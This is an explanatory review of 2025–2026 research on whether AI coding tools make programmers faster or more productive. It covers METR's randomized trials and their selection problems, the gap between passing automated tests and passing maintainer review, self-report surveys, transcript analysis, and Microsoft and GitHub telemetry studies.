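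These checks would reveal skills that people learn quickly, but not ones that take months. One participant with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience took about 25% less time with AI, which at first seemed to support a slow learning curve. After publication, a second participant told METR that they had answered the survey incorrectly and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this person down, and including them moved the estimated effect for experienced users to about zero, though two people are too few to show how much long practice helps.

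AI appeared to speed up four of the 16 participants. The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025) identifies one of them as Quentin Anthony, who took 38% less time with AI. Anthony thinks the others struggled because they treated the tools as a "magic bullet", not because they lacked skill. He may be right, but the estimates for individuals are very uncertain because each is based on only two to 28 tasks. With so few, some people would appear to work faster with AI even if it affected everyone equally.

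A reader of *On METR's AI Coding RCT* suspected that hourly pay encouraged participants to work slowly. Participants earned the same rate with and without AI, so slow work would bias the result only if AI made it easier to waste time, which is plausible when someone is waiting for an agent. Becker and colleagues chose hourly pay because a bonus for each finished task might have led people to split up their work or lower their standards. The recordings probably limited the problem. The jsdom maintainer said he rarely got distracted because he knew someone might watch them.

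METR largely accepts the objection that the participants and projects were unusual. It does not claim that AI slowed most programmers down, and it thinks AI could possibly save a lot of time in small new projects or unfamiliar code. Programmers who relied heavily on AI may also have chosen not to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. No one gave this reason during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that having to work without AI would probably keep them from joining another such trial.

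The tasks were also shorter than the participants' normal work and left out code review and design discussions. Becker and colleagues can't say which way this biased the result, because small, well-defined tasks are easier for AI but also for experts. Participants deliberately dropped 24 tasks, most often because the tasks proved too hard. METR reviewed these and found no sign that the ban on AI was the reason.

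Participants used AI in three of the 54 labelled recordings of tasks where METR had forbidden it, and did not use it in about one in six recordings where METR allowed it. Both make the two conditions more alike, which would usually make a slowdown look smaller.

The result also reflects the AI of early 2025, since participants did most of the tasks in February and March. The jsdom maintainer, who worked on one task at a time, thought running several agents at once would be more promising because he could review one agent's code while another was stuck. By February 2026, METR thought programmers were probably getting more help from AI than they had in this trial.

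### Passing tests and passing review

The slowdown seems to conflict with the rapid rise in agents' benchmark scores. When the trial took place, the best models could complete 40 to 52% of the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, which are scored automatically by running tests on the agent's code. The people who maintain a project also expect clear code, documentation, new tests and a style that matches the rest of the project.

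METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) reports how Claude 3.7 Sonnet did when working alone on 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. The agent couldn't see the tests, which came from the original human solutions. Its code passed all of a task's tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. That is close to the 40 to 44% that METR's time-horizon curve would predict for tasks of this length, so the tasks were not unusually hard for the agent.

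METR staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks, and none was ready for the project to accept.

| Problem | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Wrong formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

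Except in the first row, code that passed the tests had about as many problems as code that failed. The percentages are very rough because only four attempts passed, but they suggest that passing the tests indicated little about the other things maintainers look for.

This makes the slowdown easier to understand but doesn't fully explain it. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make the agent's code acceptable, or 26 minutes if the code had passed the tests. A programmer who needs 78 minutes to do the task herself would save 36 minutes by starting from the agent's code. For AI to slow her down, she would have to spend more than those 36 minutes writing instructions, waiting, reading the code and abandoning failed attempts. The 42-minute estimate may also be too low, because METR's staff could look for problems by comparing the agent's code with a finished human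 solution, which programmers in the trial didn't have.

The difference between test results and human review may also have been unusually large in these two projects. Both were large and had strict standards, and METR used a simple agent without instructions tailored to either project. On the other hand, METR chose only tasks whose original solutions came with tests, and those tasks may have been more clearly defined than most.

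A larger comparison avoided some of these weaknesses. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pieces of code by five AI models and 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, without knowing which were which. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human solutions, so METR divided the AI models' approval rates by 68%. A model whose code they approved 34% of the time would therefore score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than the automatic scores. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI code that passed the tests.

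The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer can usually respond to a reviewer's comments and try again. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. It considers the slowdown "slightly less surprising" given these results. Baker (2026), in *Passing tests are not enough*, reports that in February 2026 OpenAI stopped regarding SWE-bench Verified as a good measure of the best models, partly because its tests had faults and partly because models may have seen the problems in training (contamination).

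Automatic tests can overstate an agent's ability but still show accurately how fast it is improving. In METR's comparison, approval by maintainers rose about ten percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic scores. But that difference could be due to chance, and it shrank to about four points when METR counted only models that were the best at their release. The two measures sometimes improved at different times. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many more solutions passed the tests, but maintainers approved hardly any more, mostly because of poor code quality. The next model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, improved mainly in code quality. A programmer who needed finished code would therefore have noticed little change with Claude 4 Opus and more with Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

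## The repeat trial and the loss of its control group

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more programmers and newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, along with their reasons for not trusting them. Tasks took slightly less time with AI. But by then many programmers were unwilling to work without it, so the trial probably missed much of the work where AI helped most.

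### A larger trial at a third of the pay

METR collected data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller, newer and less mature ones. METR again randomized individual tasks, but paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150.

The trial was large for this kind of research. Murphy-Hill and colleagues observe that studies end up small when developers bring their own work, and cite one with 19 participants and METR's first trial, which had 16.

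| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals include zero change. The order of the two results is also unexpected, because METR had thought AI might help more in small, new projects, and the new developers worked on more of those. But the intervals overlap so much that the two groups may not differ.

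METR (2026) reported these figures as a "speedup" of −18% and −4%, which has caused confusion. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the estimate for the returning developers as "essentially unchanged" from the first trial. The estimate had moved from 19% more time to 18% less, but the review seems to treat the negative speedup as a slowdown. A blog post, *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), corrects online claims that the new trial had shown an 18% productivity boost. METR had said that the data were too compromised to give a reliable result.

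### Who stayed away and what they held back

Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex spread among open-source developers during 2025. More of the people METR approached said they did not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay and on tasks they chose themselves. One developer from the first trial was torn, wanting to help update the data but also saying, "I really like using AI!" The ten who came back are therefore not a random sample of the original 16.

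Developers who did join could still keep some tasks out of the trial. When METR surveyed them, 30% to 50% of these developers said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR thinks this affected only a minority of tasks, but it gives no figure.

The pay cut probably made this worse. One new developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. At $50 an hour, METR would have paid this person $900 more to do such a task by hand, compared with $2,700 more at the old rate. Based on interviews and surveys, METR believes that higher expectations of AI mattered more than the lower pay. That seems likely, but everyone in the new trial received the lower rate, so the trial can't separate the two causes.

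### How a fair coin toss gives a misleading answer

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks. AI cuts the time for 40 of them by 70% and makes no difference to the other 60. METR's calculation works with logarithms, so its result is close to a geometric mean of the time ratios:

all 100 tasks: 0.3^(40/100) = 0.62, or 38% less time

Now suppose that she withholds three-quarters of the 40 tasks where AI helps. She submits the remaining 10 and all 60 of the others:

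the 70 submitted tasks: 0.3^(10/70) = 0.84, or 16% less time

The trial finds less than half of the true saving. Nothing went wrong with the coin toss, which gives a fair answer for the 70 tasks, and adding more developers who behave in the same way would only produce a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. (Neither figure is the saving in total hours. If every task takes an hour by hand, AI saves 28 of the 100 hours, and 7 of the 70 in the trial.)

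Developers who refuse to join add to the same bias if AI helps them more than it helps participants. METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on how much AI helped these developers.

That conclusion depends on developers having some idea of where AI helps. If the large savings they expected on the withheld tasks were imaginary, leaving those tasks out would hardly change the result. The first trial partly supports the assumption, because its participants greatly overestimated the saving but did better with AI on the tasks where they expected it to help most. The bias is therefore probably in the direction METR describes, but its size is much harder to know.

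### Trouble after the toss

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if METR had forbidden AI on it. One finished none of these tasks, so there was nothing to compare that developer's AI-assisted tasks with. Unlike withholding a task beforehand, this biases the comparison between the tasks that remain. If people give up on the tasks that turn out to be slowest by hand, the average time for the remaining tasks without AI will be too low, and the study will understate AI's advantage.

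Timing tasks also became difficult because some developers started an agent on one task and worked on something unrelated while they waited. For example, a developer might run agents on two tasks that would each take an hour by hand, switch between them, and finish both after 80 minutes. If she records 80 minutes for each task, AI appears to have slowed her down by a third. If she splits the time and records 40 minutes for each, AI appears to have saved her a third of the time. The second figure better describes how long the work took, but if only one of the tasks belongs to the trial, she has to guess how much of the 80 minutes to count.

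Some developers also told METR that the finished work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. Others had switched to kinds of tasks that suited the agents. METR judged all these problems less serious than the missing people and tasks, though it didn't quantify any of them.

METR's statements about the result vary in confidence. The February report calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any increase in speed since early 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the data suggest "material acceleration", but also calls the trial method unreliable. METR based its belief that AI had become more helpful partly on conversations with participants, although its first trial had shown how badly participants could misjudge how much AI helped them.

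### Looking for the missing savings in the data

METR published the data, and a blogger, TFD, reanalysed them in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) to see how much selection might matter. TFD estimated that tasks took 6% less time with AI across the whole sample. TFD then separated out the tasks on which developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour. The estimated saving in time was 12% on those tasks and 5% on the rest.

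The gap is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence. TFD tried several cut-offs, chose one because it gave a large difference, and reports no margins of error. A cut-off in minutes also sorts tasks partly by length. AI can't save an hour on a task that would take 50 minutes by hand, but a 20-hour task qualifies with an expected saving of 5%.

TFD also estimated a separate effect for each developer. The largest was a 25% reduction in time. To get a rough idea of the bias, TFD assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, that the missing tasks were like those with a large expected saving, and that the missing developers were like the one who gained most. This gave an overall saving of about 20%. These assumptions favour a high figure, and TFD says the estimate is not a best guess.

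But the missing tasks could be more extreme than anything in the data. Suppose developers withheld 30% of their tasks, as in the example of the 100 tasks, and AI saved 6% of the time on the rest. If the withheld tasks resemble the submitted tasks on which developers expected a large saving, AI saves 12% on them, and the true average is only about 8%. If AI saves 70% on them, the true average is about 33%. The benefit is therefore much larger than measured only if the withheld tasks are quite unlike the submitted ones. The developer with the 20-hour tasks clearly thought they were, but nobody timed any of the withheld tasks without AI, so the data can't show whether the true average is closer to 8% or 33%.

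### Designs that might replace it

METR listed several ways to continue, some of which give up on randomized trials, such as surveys and the study of developers' recorded sessions with AI. The smallest change to the trial itself would be to make it short and intense, possibly with higher pay, since people may accept a few days without AI when they would refuse several months. Higher pay would be expensive. If the 800 tasks in the second trial took two hours each, the average in the first, wages came to about $80,000, and the old rate would have tripled that. Developers who know that the trial lasts only a week could also postpone the tasks they want to give to an agent.

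METR could instead randomize by developer, so that each person uses AI for every task or for none. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks. But more people would refuse to join, because anyone who dislikes doing half their work without AI would dislike doing all of it that way even more. The estimate would also be less precise. Suppose developers differ in their usual speed by a factor of 1.5 (one standard deviation) even after adjusting for the difficulty of their tasks. With 57 people split into two groups, a trial of a tool that had no effect could easily produce an estimate anywhere from 19% less time to 23% more, however many tasks each person did.

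Setting everyone the same task prevents developers from withholding tasks and lets researchers measure more than speed. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 59 computer science students wrote a program with either a coding agent or a chatbot, took a quiz on the code, and then extended it. Those with the agent were more productive at first, but they understood the code less well, which made it harder to extend. The study is limited because its participants were students who received extra course credit, and no group worked without AI.

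The main weakness of an assigned task is that the researcher's choice of task can determine the result. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts the large saving in the web-server experiment with the slowdown in METR's first trial and attributes the difference to task complexity. The participants differed too, but nobody could have predicted one result from the other. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) raises the related objection that assigned tasks don't reveal whether developers get more of their actual work done. METR had let developers choose their own tasks to avoid this problem.

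METR has since tried a fixed task in which nobody has to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on November 30, 2026, participants had to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

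This design avoids the refusals, and counting only active time avoids some of the confusion about waiting for agents. But it doesn't measure the whole value of AI, and the measured speed-up depends on when timing stops. If the Opus 4.6 group had almost reached its final performance after six hours, stopping then would have given a noticeably smaller speed-up. The study is also a pilot on one task, chosen from a kind of work in which a computer can score every improvement.

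### What refusal says about usefulness

Some commentators have treated the missing control group as a finding in itself. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) takes developers' refusal to work without AI as a sign that its value is real. The article *coding was never a bottleneck*, on the publisher O'Reilly's website, argues that the problem is "a signal about where we are and where we're headed" rather than a failure of METR's method.

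The developers who refused gave up paid work to keep using AI, which is stronger evidence that they valued it than a polite survey answer would be. Their refusal doesn't show that AI made them faster, since most participants in the first trial kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down. One developer in the second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. A taxi is usually faster than walking, but many people would take one even when heavy traffic made it slower, so preferring AI doesn't establish that it saves time.

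Developers may also become slower at coding by hand after a year of leaving most of it to agents. If a trial then took AI away from them, the slowdown it measured would be real, but part of it would come from lost practice rather than from what AI added to their original ability.

The growth in refusals is somewhat more informative than the refusals themselves. Nobody gave this reason for declining when METR recruited for the first trial, but less than a year later it was common enough to spoil the second. Developers' expectations of AI had changed, and better tools are the most natural explanation. But the pay had fallen by two-thirds and most of the people were new, so the number of refusals can't replace a measurement of speed. Researchers could learn more by offering developers different rates at random and recording how much they require to work without AI. This would measure how much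 money the tool is worth to them, including any value they place on comfort.

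## Time saved against value produced: surveys and transcripts in 2026

Because too few programmers were willing to work without AI, METR also tried methods that let everyone keep using it. It asked people how much AI helped them and analysed records of its own staff's work with coding agents. Both methods are cheap, but they depend on a guess about how the work would have gone without AI.

"Productive" also needs a clear definition. Speed uplift is how much longer a person's current tasks would have taken without AI. Value uplift is how much more valuable their total work is because of AI. Someone can truthfully report a large speed uplift and a small value uplift for the same month.

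### What technical workers reported

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people, including 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average they had programmed for 12 years but had used coding agents for only seven months.

METR asked respondents one question about speed and three about value, which it defined as whatever the respondent, their team or its leaders would find valuable. For the value questions, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's; how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would have to hire to replace them; and what fraction of the value they would still have produced without AI.

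| Quantity | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Speed uplift, around March 2026 | 3 times |
| Value uplift, around March 2026, depending on the question | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Value uplift in March 2025, from memory | 1.3 times |
| Value uplift in March 2026, same wording | 2 times |
| Value uplift in March 2027, forecast | 2.5 times |

People gave the answers in the last three rows in one sitting, so the apparent trend is weak evidence of real change. Anyone who feels that AI has improved a lot will naturally put last year's figure below this year's. The 1.3 for March 2025 is also close to what programmers in METR's first trial believed at that time, when AI was in fact slowing them down.

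METR found respondents through GitHub, university directories, its staff's contacts and X. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, though the rate was far higher among METR's staff and their acquaintances. METR paid about 70% of participants, $200 on average. People who finish a long survey about AI probably use it more, or have stronger opinions about it, than those who don't respond, so the medians may not hold for technical workers in general.

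### Why hours saved exceed value gained

Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data in an hour, when it would have taken her three days by hand. Her speed uplift on that task is very large. But without AI she wouldn't have built the dashboard at all, and her project would have been only slightly worse.

*LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) compares some of the time saved with AI to the discount on a Cadillac sold for the price of a Toyota. A driver who would otherwise have bought the Toyota gets a nicer car, but she gains less than the full discount because she would never have paid full price for the Cadillac. Cunningham gives the example of spending five minutes a day on literature reviews with ChatGPT that would take eight hours by hand. Counted by time saved, he now does 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day, but he would never have spent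 eight hours a day on literature reviews. Researchers at METR, where Cunningham works, call such work "Cadillac tasks".

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, describe how one of them began building apps for personal use once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one on the first attempt. Earlier tools had also reduced the work of building such apps, but not by enough for him to bother. He had built almost none before, which suggests that the apps were not worth much to him. Kwa (2026) lists similar work at METR, such as diagramming how all of a project's tasks depend on one another and redoing all of a project's statistics to check a single result.

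Suppose AI makes a researcher 1.25 times as fast at her core work and ten times as fast at building dashboards. Before AI, she spent 90% of her 40-hour week on core work. Now she spends half the week on dashboards.

| | Hours before AI | Hours with AI | Hours the new work would take without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core work | 36 | 20 | 25 |
| Dashboards | 4 | 20 | 200 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 225 |

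With AI, her old week's work would take 36 ÷ 1.25 + 4 ÷ 10 = 29.2 hours. Her new week's work would take 225 hours without it. There are therefore two ways to calculate her uplift:

old mix of tasks: 40 ÷ 29.2 = 1.37 times

new mix of tasks: 225 ÷ 40 = 5.6 times

Neither figure measures the gain in value. The lower one assumes she keeps core work and dashboards in the same proportions, although dashboards now take far less time, so it leaves out anything she gains by changing the mix. The higher one values 200 hours' worth of dashboards at 200 hours of her time, but when dashboards took that long to make, she spent only four hours a week on them. In an hour with AI, she can now produce either 1.25 hours' worth of core work or ten hours' worth of dashboards. It therefore makes sense for her to build another dashboard even if, per hour of manual work replaced, it is only an eighth as valuable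 as core work, but the higher figure counts it at full value.

Cunningham and Whitfill prove that the gain in value lies between the two figures, assuming that the person divides her time to produce the most value, that she knows how much AI speeds up each task, and that doubling everything she produces doubles its value. But a range from 1.37 to 5.6 is too wide to be much help.

How far she shifted her time provides a way to narrow it. Economists describe how readily people switch to whatever has become cheaper with a number called the elasticity of substitution. If that number is constant, an extension of Cunningham's formula gives:

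value uplift = (0.9 × 1.25^k + 0.1 × 10^k)^(1/k)

Here k is the elasticity minus one. The time needed to make a dashboard fell by a factor of eight relative to core work, and the ratio of dashboard time to core time rose ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1. So 8^k = 9, which makes k about 1.06 and the value uplift about 2.2 times. Cunningham warns that assuming a constant elasticity is risky when the time savings are this large. For example, someone may want a few dashboards very much but have no use for a fiftieth.

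The gain can also fall below the lower figure if she chooses badly. In the example, her core output drops from 36 hours' worth a week to 25. If the first four hours' worth of dashboards were as valuable as core work and the other 196 were useless, her week would be worth over a quarter less than before she had AI, and her speed uplift would still be 5.6. This could happen if she builds dashboards for fun or overestimates how much they help.

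METR had expected its survey to show a larger gap between speed and value. In its example, an academic who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand has a speed uplift of 3.9, even with no speed-up on anything else. The median of 3 may mean that most respondents had not shifted their work very far. But METR thinks people commonly answer such questions in terms of speed, so some may have estimated speed when asked about value.

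### Checking the answers against one another

METR asked about value in three ways, partly to see whether people gave consistent answers. Someone who says that without AI she would have needed two months to match last month's work should also say that she would have produced half the value, but the answers to these two questions differed noticeably. METR also expected people to name a larger number of copies of themselves than months, because work is hard to divide among several people, but found no clear sign of this. The three measures were moderately correlated.

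METR gave each response points for signs of carelessness, such as claiming more experience with agents than with AI tools of any kind. The most common problem was a working week whose parts added up to far more than 100%. METR removed ten of the original 359 responses, and about a third of respondents had no such problems. A stricter or looser limit on points hardly changed most of the results, but it did change the median speed uplift of 3.

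These checks catch careless answers but not sincere mistakes. A person who wrongly believes that AI has doubled the value of her work can answer all three questions consistently.

METR therefore examined the answers of seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. Only two had published work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. It doubted another two because what they described did not fit its impression of what agents could do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value. The other two gave too little information to judge. Seven extreme answers barely affect a median, so these findings don't refute the survey's main figures.

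### Estimating the missing hours from transcripts

Transcripts of sessions with an agent show what people asked for and what they got, so researchers don't have to rely on memory for those details. METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. For each person and day, it divided the estimated time the same work would have taken without AI by the time the person spent with AI.

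To measure time spent working with AI, METR split the day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person typed at least one message. It counted each window once, even if the person was working with several agents, which avoids the double counting that affected the repeat trial. But the method probably misses some reading and thinking. Someone who studies an agent's code for half an hour between two messages adds only about 20 minutes to the total, which makes AI appear to save more time than it did.

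Estimating the time without AI took more guesswork. GPT-4o shortened the transcripts but kept the code changes. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the parts that had succeeded. Its instructions were to count rejected work, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents as zero, and to leave out repairs to trivial bugs that the agent had caused. It usually treated a request as successful if the user moved on without complaining.

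METR compared GPT-5's time estimates with 34 estimates by staff, 26 of them for the person's own sessions. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the staff's and correlated closely with them (0.83 on a logarithmic scale). GPT-5 usually gave longer times than the staff did. Averaging over many sessions would reduce the random errors but not this bias.

The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 times for one staff member to about 13 times for another. METR presents these figures as a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive AI made each person, because its judge gave long estimates of how long tasks would take by hand and because some were Cadillac tasks, which people would not have done without AI. One staff member judged that three and a half of eight pull requests would not have existed without AI. Those three and a half accounted for about 47% of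 the time that all eight would have taken by hand.

The transcripts also leave out the rest of the workday. METR's example is a researcher who spends four hours coding with a fourfold time saving and four hours in meetings with none. Without AI, her day would have taken 20 hours instead of eight, so her overall time saving is 2.5-fold. METR calls the bound soft because someone could gain even more from AI on work the transcripts don't cover, though it doubts this was true of its staff.

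The person with the highest figure kept an average of at least 2.3 agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Running several agents may have multiplied this person's output, but it may also have made it easier to start tasks that weren't worth doing one at a time. If the gain is real, METR's trials, which assigned tasks one by one, would understate the benefit for people who work this way.

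Anthropic has used conversations with Claude to estimate its effect on the whole economy. It found that people used Claude for tasks making up about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that those tasks took 80% less time, a fivefold speed-up. That gives a gain of roughly 0.11 × ln 5, or about 17%. METR objects that the fivefold speed-up applies to the particular requests people made. Someone may translate one paragraph five times as fast with Claude, but a translator's other work may not speed up as much. People bring Claude the requests it handles well, and they make more of those requests once the work takes less time.

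### How far to trust self-reports in 2026

Programmers in the 2025 trial overestimated their speedup from AI by a factor of about 1.5. If respondents to the 2026 survey overestimated by the same factor, their reported value uplift of 1.4 to 2 times would really be 0.9 to 1.3 times. But the respondents were different people, used much stronger tools and answered a different question, so there is no particular reason to expect the same error.

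Kwa attributes the earlier misjudgement partly to inexperience with AI. That may be right, although participants in the trial who had already used Cursor slowed down about as much as the others. Practice teaches people how long a task takes with AI, but to estimate the time saved they also need to know how long it would take without AI. Someone who has left most of her coding to agents for a year may remember less clearly how long it took by hand.

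Better tools are a stronger reason to believe there is some gain. A programmer whose tasks vary from ten minutes to four hours can easily mistake a small loss for a small gain, but she is less likely to perceive a doubling when there is no gain at all. The tools have also improved since the survey. If all the respondents' work had sped up by the 1.8 times that METR measured in its November pilot, their forecast of 2.5 for March 2027 would already look too low, though a pilot on one task is weak evidence.

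A real sacrifice to keep using AI is better evidence of its value than an opinion. Some programmers turned down paid work in METR's second trial to avoid working without AI. In the survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. If pay were proportional to the value of a person's work, that would imply a value uplift of 1 ÷ 0.71, or about 1.4 times, which is at the bottom of the range of uplifts that respondents reported.

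The match is less impressive than it looks because nobody had to pay, and because METR had Claude estimate the salaries from respondents' employers and locations. Some respondents offered more than their estimated salary. Most employees also don't receive the full value of what they produce, so even an honest answer may reflect how pleasant AI makes the job more than how much it adds for the employer. METR suggests asking employers what they would pay, and taking AI away from some respondents for a month.

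*Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed survey answers from 2,989 developers at the bank BNY Mellon. While 86% were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. Nearly 400 were very satisfied although they reported saving no more than 30 minutes. This suggests that liking a tool doesn't automatically lead people to report large time savings, at least when researchers ask about satisfaction and time separately. The survey doesn't show that the reported savings are accurate, and it could not have detected a doubling of anyone's output because the highest possible answer was "2+ hours".

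InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that in a yearly survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said they saved ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. METR's respondents, by contrast, thought their gains had grown. Coding models improved over the year between Atlassian's surveys, so the tools are unlikely to have become less useful. Developers may have started taking last year's savings for granted, or spent more of their time checking AI's output. The mix of people who answered may also have changed. Because any of these could change the results, a rise or fall in self-reported savings is poor evidence of a change in the models.

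Wording matters just as much in surveys at AI companies. Kwa reports that Anthropic's staff gave a median uplift of 4 times in March 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that this figure is very unlikely to be right if it means that AI helps the company as much as having everyone work four times as fast without AI. It offers a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 times. But staff might reasonably answer "four" if they were estimating how much longer last week's tasks would have taken without AI. In May, METR (2026) criticised a different Anthropic survey, reported in February, for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. METR also noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

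METR's own employees reported lower value uplift than any other group in its survey. They knew about the 2025 trial better than anyone, so they may have corrected for the tendency to overestimate. They may also have overcorrected and reported less than they gained. Or AI may help less with their work, or they may have fewer chances to switch to tasks where it helps a lot. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

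The transcript analysis gives that view a little support. When METR asked several of the staff at the end of a day how much faster Claude Code had made their work, every answer was lower than the estimate based on GPT-5's judgment. But that estimate was probably too high, so the staff's cautious answers could have been about right or too low. METR could test part of the explanation by telling a random half of its next respondents about the 2025 trial before they answer. If that half's estimates fell to the level of the staff's, knowledge of the trial would be enough to explain the difference. METR would still need to time some of the work without AI to learn which group's estimates were more accurate.

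## From more code to finished software and faster research, 2026

Companies also keep telemetry, automatic records of which tools their programmers use and what they produce. In 2026 several researchers used these records to measure output directly instead of asking people about it. Nobody had randomly assigned access to the AI, so the researchers still had to estimate what the same people would have produced without it. Counting code changes also doesn't measure how much the changes were worth.

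### Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents

Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied two agents that engineers run by typing commands, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Their use at Microsoft took off around January 5, 2026. The researchers selected engineers who used either agent that week and counted the pull requests they merged each day until April 29. (A pull request is merged once the project accepts it into the main code.)

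The researchers built a "synthetic control" to predict what these engineers would have merged without the agents. They randomly divided a sample of engineers who never used either agent into ten groups and averaged each group's daily output. They then used a statistical model and 15 months of earlier data to find the combination of these averages that best matched the adopters' output. From January 5, the same combination served as the prediction. A holiday or a company-wide deadline affects adopters and non-adopters alike, so it doesn't distort the comparison.

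Adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. In an earlier study of open-source projects that adopted the code editor Cursor, the gain disappeared by the third month. The 24% is in addition to any gain from the Copilot tools that Microsoft's engineers already had in their editors.

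As a check, the researchers reran the analysis as if the rollout had happened on October 6, 2025, a date when it should show no effect. The estimated change was −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to +8.6%. This suggests that adopters weren't already pulling ahead in the autumn, but the check can't detect anything else that began in January. An engineer's odds of trying Copilot CLI were about three times as high if more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager had used it. Adopters were therefore concentrated in certain parts of the company, and if a few of those parts were preparing a product launch that spring, many adopters would have been unusually busy at the same time.

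The control group may also have made the gain look too large. An engineer who moved to a project with little coding in February had less reason to try an agent, so was more likely to count as someone who never used one. Engineers like this would lower the predicted output.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks without one, and 50% more when they used it on five or more days. As with the earlier study of Copilot use at Microsoft, a busy week could raise both agent use and merged pull requests, so the researchers treat this result only as an association. In the same kind of comparison, the increase was 25% for Copilot CLI users and 11% for Claude Code users. Engineers may have used the two agents for different tasks, or Copilot CLI may better suit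 the way Microsoft works. Microsoft owns GitHub, which makes Copilot CLI, and all three researchers work for Microsoft.

Some of the additional pull requests were for work people would otherwise have skipped. One engineer used an agent to split a huge test project into five files, a change the engineer "never would have taken on in the past". The change counts as output, but its value to the company is unclear.

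### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a much larger study, followed output further towards the finished product. It combined public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code, with Microsoft's data on who used Copilot. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* presented the study to a general audience in September 2026.

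They compared three generations of tools: code completion, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that complete a task on their own. The average developer's commits, which are saved bundles of related changes, rose by about 40% with code completion, 140% with the first kind of agent added and 180% with all three. The effect of all three shrank at each later stage:

| Stage of production | Output relative to no AI |
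|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

To get these figures, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had a similar record of commits and had also made a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They went back a year because many developers who seem not to use AI in 2025 may be using it privately, which would hide part of its effect, and those who really don't use it may be becoming less active.

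People often try a new tool when they start a busy project, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. Demirer and colleagues reduced this problem by requiring the matched developers to be active on the same date. They also applied the method to two coding tools without AI and found very small effects. For Claude Code, however, they dated adoption by the first time someone saved a file of instructions for it in a public project. A developer might well do that when starting a serious piece of work, so some of the rise in code could have happened anyway.

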